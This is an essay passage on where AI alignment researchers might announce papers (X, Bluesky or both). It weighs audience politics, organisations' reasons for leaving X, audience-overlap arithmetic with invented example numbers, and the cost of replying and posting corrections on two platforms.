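Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that the groups then warned that states choosing to regulate could lose money from the whole $42 billion broadband program, not just the $500 million meant for AI. When Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to a weaker version, the groups pointed to what they called a loophole that would end Tennessee's protections for children and artists. Blackburn backed out and joined two Democrats in opposing the moratorium, and the Senate removed it.

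The groups needed to reach only a few senators and their aides, rather than 100 million people, while there was still time to change the bill. Their argument was about money and state law rather than alignment, so the case does not show that a technical paper would have had the same effect. But it suggests that an author might influence a bill more by explaining what a result means for one of its clauses than by seeking a larger audience.

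Alignment research can also reach governments through official reports. Yoshua Bengio led the experts who wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, first published in full in January 2025 with the backing of about 30 countries. They reviewed research on several dangers, including loss of human control over AI. Such a report also gives officials an outside judgment of how strong the evidence is, which a paper's author cannot provide. Researchers whose papers were reviewed may have posted on X, on Bluesky or not at all.

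In principle, researchers could use altmetrics to check whether papers that attract more posts are later mentioned in more government reports. A correlation would not show that the posts led to the mentions, because an important finding may attract both. The count would also miss much of the influence on legislation. If the Senate aide rewrites a testing rule after a phone call about the deception paper, the bill will not cite the paper.

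### What an author loses by choosing one platform

Pew's figures differ sharply by influencers' politics. Pew classified them by whether they openly identified with a party or ideology, or supported a candidate, in 2024.

| Influencers' politics | Have an X account | Have a Bluesky account |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 75% | 69% |
| Right-leaning | 87% | 15% |
| No clear leaning | 83% | 47% |

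Suppose congressional aides had accounts at the same rates, and a researcher wanted to share the deception paper with 100 Democratic aides and 100 Republican ones. A post on Bluesky could reach at most 69 of the Democrats and 15 of the Republicans, while a post on X could reach at most 75 Democrats and 87 Republicans.

The real rates for aides could be quite different from those for influencers, because influencers have audiences to keep, while an aide may use a platform only to read. Even on X, the ranking algorithm would probably not show the announcement to an aide who mostly reads about farm policy.

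Still, the lawmakers' responses to Coxon fit Pew's finding that people on the left had mostly kept their X accounts. Sanders and Cantwell both used X for AI announcements in September 2026. These posts are better evidence about lawmakers' press offices than about the aides who draft bills, who may have different habits.

An author who posts only on Bluesky therefore risks missing nearly all Republicans. In September 2026, missing them was a serious loss for anyone hoping to influence federal law, because Republicans decided which bills came to a vote in both chambers of Congress.

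The loss from posting only on X is smaller and harder to see. Researchers would miss people on the left who have closed their X accounts, and perhaps some academics who advise Democrats. For example, a law professor who advises a committee on AI might have joined Bluesky and stopped reading X.

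## The case for staying on X, leaving it or posting on both

People who leave X usually say that they object to supporting the platform at all or that it no longer brings them readers. Better audience figures could resolve the complaint about readers, but not an objection to Elon Musk's conduct.

### Leaving on principle

Statewatch, which researches civil liberties in Europe, said that staying on X "would conflict with both our values and our mission." It accused the platform of amplifying hate and conspiracy theories while sidelining people who argue for inclusion and justice. Someone who accepts this reasoning should leave even if X still brings them many readers.

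The Knight Institute at Columbia University had more reason than most to stay on X, because it defends free speech and valued arguing with its critics on Twitter. Its first major lawsuit challenged Donald Trump's blocking of his critics there. But it objected to one owner having so much influence over public debate, and to X suing researchers who study how the platform affects society. The institute represents such researchers in court. It paused its X account and moved its effort to Bluesky, where users have more control over their feeds. It acknowledged that Bluesky was seen as "a sandbox for liberals and progressives" and hoped the platform would outgrow that image.

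Alignment researchers may have a further objection to staying on X, since it belongs to a company that develops AI and its terms allow training on users' posts. A researcher who thinks that company is careless might not want to help it. But leaving would withhold only future posts and replies. The company can still read the researcher's papers on arXiv, and other developers can collect posts from Bluesky.

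Harassment is a more personal reason to leave. Audrey Drotos, a graduate student at the University of Michigan, told The Transmitter that Twitter was "so full of ads, bots and Nazis" that it had started to feel unsafe. *Why you should join Bluesky* (2024), a post addressed mainly to computer scientists, complains that academics waste time arguing with accounts that are almost certainly bots. It also describes graphic advertisements for AI tools that claim to undress women in photographs.

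Critics often accuse people who leave X of hiding from opinions they dislike. Sætra (2024), in *Leaving X*, replies that many are also rejecting the hostile style of argument there. He asks whether reasonable people have a duty to visit 4chan, a message board known for abuse. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that scientists are obliged to stay on X. It is less helpful to an author who wants to reach AI engineers, because the engineers are on X and few are on 4chan. AI researchers who leave to escape hostility may also meet it on Bluesky, as Hugging Face's staff did.

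One researcher's departure makes almost no difference to X, but it might influence colleagues. Quelle and colleagues found that academics tended to join Bluesky soon after their contacts did. Most kept their X accounts, however, so this is weak evidence that one departure from X would lead to others.

### Leaving because few people see the posts

The digital rights group EFF left X in April 2026 and began its explanation with numbers. The last column shows its average views per post.

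| Year | EFF's posts | Views | Views per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 to 10 a day | 50 to 100 million a month | About 330,000 |
| 2024 | 2,500 | About 2 million a month | About 9,600 |
| 2025 | 1,500 | About 13 million in the year | About 8,700 |

EFF's views per post on X fell by about 97% between 2018 and 2025, and nearly all of the fall came before 2025. EFF's statement gives no figures for Bluesky or Mastodon, so it does not show whether EFF does better elsewhere. A post with 8,700 views on X could still be one of its most widely seen.

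EFF remains on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, although it has criticized them for years. It says the people who most need its help often depend on those platforms. The same could be true of people on X, so EFF's decision to treat X differently rests largely on its claim that few people there now see its posts.

A representative of Privacy Guides, which gives advice on online privacy, reported a different experience in the forum thread *EFF is Leaving X*. Judging by replies and other real engagement, X and Mastodon were about equally useful to the group, but X reached a more varied audience, while Mastodon's users mostly resembled existing forum members. The representative thought activists should use whichever platforms reach the most people outside their cause "for as long as you can." Another forum member had seen the same steep decline as EFF. An author would therefore do better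 to check the figures for their own posts than to rely on another account's.

Some claims about who is on X also depend on the country. About a year after Musk's purchase, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decision-making, stopped posting on X, saying that policymakers and civil society no longer met there. That may have been true in Germany, where dozens of universities later left, but it is not true in Washington, where members of Congress used X to respond to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

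Most scientists in Shiffman and Wester's survey found X less useful for their work than before, but the survey was open only to people already on Bluesky. An AI researcher whose colleagues still announce their papers on X could easily have the opposite experience.

Many people weigh both principle and readership. SOMO, a Dutch group that campaigns against corporate power, had long been uneasy about using large companies' platforms to criticize such companies. It left X at the end of 2024 because "the value of communicating is now outweighed by how the platform operates." A much larger audience might have justified staying for SOMO, but Statewatch's statement suggests that audience size would have made little difference to its decision.

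### Staying to persuade people who disagree

In a Bluesky post in November 2024, Surya Ganguli of Stanford University urged scientists to defend research funding on X, saying the argument had to reach people beyond "the choir in our beautiful blue bubble here." He linked to his own post on X.

Ganguli was writing about research funding, but his reasoning applies to any attempt to change minds. An alignment author gains little by persuading people who already worry about AI. Capabilities researchers, industry commentators and many risk skeptics are on X. Fischer and Mills mention live technology shows on the platform, such as TBPN, which OpenAI bought and whose audience is small but full of AI insiders.

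If the author mainly wants to persuade AI critics, the same reasoning favors Bluesky, where many of them post.

X's ranking program may not show a user's posts to their opponents, even though they share the platform. Replying to a better-known person can help, because that person's followers may read the exchange. One user in the LessWrong thread *Why is a significant amount of content by some rationality adjacent people…* described using Twitter mainly for such replies, which were meant for onlookers and aimed more at "correcting the record" than at conversation. The user found this a bit sad but thought it improved public debate overall.

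Nobody appears to have measured how often such replies change a capabilities researcher's mind, so there is better evidence that staying on X reaches this audience than that it persuades them.

### Staying out of the argument

Others on LessWrong think that using Twitter damages people's judgment and that alignment researchers have more to lose from this than most. In *lc's Shortform*, the user lc argued that people cannot follow politics or current events on Twitter and "not go a little crazy," and that even careful people end up sharing falsehoods, usually by reposting other people's claims.

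Asked for an example, lc chose a post that Eliezer Yudkowsky had shared in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The post said that companies using CrowdStrike pass one part of a security audit with a single check mark, while those using a competitor face a long and expensive inspection. lc, who runs a company that sells security software, said no such difference existed. lc thought the claim would have sounded believable to anyone who, like Yudkowsky, had no special knowledge of security audits.

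Another user replied that the post was exaggerated but had a real basis. Companies do buy products like CrowdStrike's partly because they make audits easier. lc answered that the specific claim was still false.

Readers also disagreed about whether the problem was general. One estimated a 70% to 90% chance that a person they respected would be angrier and less thoughtful on Twitter. This reader had blocked the site after noticing the same change in themselves. Another used Twitter for about 45 minutes a day, denied spreading misinformation and invited people to look for examples. These are personal impressions, and people already frustrated with Twitter may have been more likely to join the discussion.

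Moving to Bluesky might not help much. In *going semi-viral on Bluesky just made me miss blogging*, a blogger who often criticizes Musk describes how a post mocking him got a lot of attention there. Many of the replies were superficial, and the blogger began to wonder whether social platforms make it too easy to respond.

A researcher could avoid some of the harm by writing elsewhere and using X only to share the finished piece. When a LessWrong user suggested this, a strong opponent of Twitter agreed that it would be less damaging because it avoids the rapid cycle of posting and seeking approval. Another user, who stayed off Twitter, thought people in AI policy might still need it.

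Papers by researchers who use neither platform can still be discussed there, since colleagues and accounts such as AK's post other people's work. But those researchers will not be present to correct misunderstandings.

### How many readers a second post adds

Posting on both platforms is a common compromise. Angeline Dukes, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, told The Transmitter she would do this because "I would hate to exclude people who might choose to stay on Twitter." Even *Why you should join Bluesky*, which urges people to stop using Twitter, ends by pointing out that they can keep their accounts.

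People also kept using Twitter during the earlier move to Mastodon. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) examined about 2,000 Twitter users who joined Mastodon and found that 99.1% posted on Twitter in the 30 days after registering. A month is too short to show how long they kept up both accounts.

The benefit of a second post depends on how much the two audiences overlap. Suppose an author has 10,000 readers on X and 3,000 on Bluesky, and 2,000 of them use both:

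readers added by Bluesky = 3,000 − 2,000 = 1,000

If an author has 10,000 readers on X and 3,000 on Bluesky, and 2,000 people read the author on both, the total audience is 11,000. An author who starts on Bluesky would gain 8,000 new readers by adding X.

The value of an extra 1,000 readers depends on who they are. The next table divides the same invented audience into groups.

| Readers | On X | Added by posting on Bluesky | Increase |
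|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| AI critics | 200 | 300 | 150% |
| Everyone else | 8,800 | 680 | 8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

In this example, an author who wants a laboratory to change its training methods could reasonably skip Bluesky, but one who wants to know what AI critics think of the paper would reach more than twice as many of them by also posting there.

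The calculation so far assumes that every reader sees every post. If instead each reader on X has a 20% chance of seeing the announcement there and each reader on Bluesky has a 30% chance, the X post reaches 2,000 people. The Bluesky post adds 300 of the 1,000 people who use only Bluesky and 480 of the 1,600 who use both platforms but missed the announcement on X. Together these are 780 more readers, an increase of 39%. The gain would be smaller if people who miss a post on one platform tend to be away from the other too.

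One researcher's figures suggest that a platform's size can be a poor guide to how many readers it sends to a piece of writing. *What a month of blog analytics taught me about social media platforms* (2025) describes sharing every new blog post on X, Bluesky and LinkedIn for 30 days. Of the visits from these three sites, 51.4% came from LinkedIn, 26.0% from Bluesky and 22.7% from X. One announcement got more than 9,000 views on X but led only about 100 people to open the post.

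The blogger had more followers on Bluesky than on the other two platforms and praised its astronomy community, so an AI researcher's results might be quite different. The figures count visits, not distinct people, and do not show how many readers used more than one site. Still, they suggest that authors who compare only X and Bluesky may be overlooking LinkedIn.

Bluesky has lost about half its monthly users since late 2024, but *Активна база користувачів Bluesky скорочується* (Сизов, 2026) reports that those who remain use it fairly regularly. In June 2026, its daily users equaled about 29% of its monthly users, roughly the same as on Threads. *Bluesky Gets a Midterms Bump, Ships Pronouns-in-Bios Feature* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Bluesky's chief executive as saying that posts and likes doubled on the day of the US midterm elections in November. People who came back to talk about an election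 may have no interest in AI research, so one busy day gives an author little reason to change plans.

### Replies and corrections in two places

Copying an announcement to a second platform takes a minute, but answering the replies can take much longer. If a paper draws 30 questions on X and 10 on Bluesky, and each answer takes five minutes, an author who posts on both spends an extra 50 minutes answering the Bluesky questions. Some of the questions will be the same, but people on one platform can't see the answers posted on the other.

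An author could announce the paper on both platforms but answer questions on only one. This saves time but excludes people without an account on that platform. If the author chooses X, the people excluded may include the AI critics the author posted on Bluesky to reach.

Corrections are a more serious problem. If a Bluesky user points out that the paper's main chart has the wrong labels and the author posts a corrected chart there, the 8,000 people who read the author only on X won't see that post.

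Posting the correction on both platforms helps only partly. If 2,000 people saw the original on X and each has a 20% chance of seeing the correction, about 1,600 will miss it. The true number may be lower, because X tends to show people posts from accounts they have responded to before. But a correction is usually less interesting than the result it corrects, and other people may keep sharing the original chart.

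### Ways to make posting on both easier

Cross-posting tools, which send the same announcement to several platforms at once, have become more limited on X. Digital Today reports that in April 2026 X raised its fee to 20 cents for automated posts with links and stopped outside tools from following accounts, liking posts or quoting them. An author who wants to quote the original announcement in a correction must therefore do it by hand.

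The fee hardly matters to individual researchers, since two announcements a month would cost $4.80 a year. X also no longer requires developers to choose between flat-rate plans at $200 and $5,000, according to Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026).

Bridges go further by letting people on one network see and answer posts from another. *Fediverse Sharing* (2025) examined what happened after Threads introduced such a link with Mastodon. Users on each side rarely mentioned the other platform, and a small number of interactions accounted for most of the contact between them, so people evidently also need a reason to talk to each other.

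X has no comparable link with Bluesky. OpenMedia's *We're leaving X* calls for platforms to let people export their contacts and communicate with users of other services. OpenMedia stopped posting on X in January 2026, but it told supporters who could not leave yet that they could keep sharing its work there. A research group could also stop posting and rely on colleagues to announce its papers on X, though it would have less control over how they described the results.

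Custom feeds can also help an author who rarely uses Bluesky find readers there. *Why you should join Bluesky* recommends a machine learning feed called blueskAI and an account that posts daily digests of arXiv's language-processing papers. The digests can include a paper whose author has never used Bluesky, but the automated account won't answer readers' questions. More selective feeds, such as Greenwood and Garg's, can include a paper only if someone has posted about it on Bluesky.

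An author can keep replies and corrections together on a permanent web page. The author links to the page in every announcement, dates each correction and answers the main objections once. When someone repeats a question on either platform, the author can reply with a link.

But most people who see an announcement will never open that page. If they click at the rate the blogger saw on X, about 1%, then about 28 of the 2,780 people who saw the announcement in the earlier example would visit it, so an important correction has to make sense in the post itself.

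Forum posts serve a similar purpose, and a newsletter's writer can send a correction to everyone who received the original account. In the LessWrong thread about posts that appear only on X, one user preferred weekly or monthly summaries to copies of every post. A summary could include the best objections from both platforms, but somebody would have to read both to write it. LessWrong's readers already take an interest in AI risk, so an author who wants to reach an illustrator angry about AI art would have to do so elsewhere.
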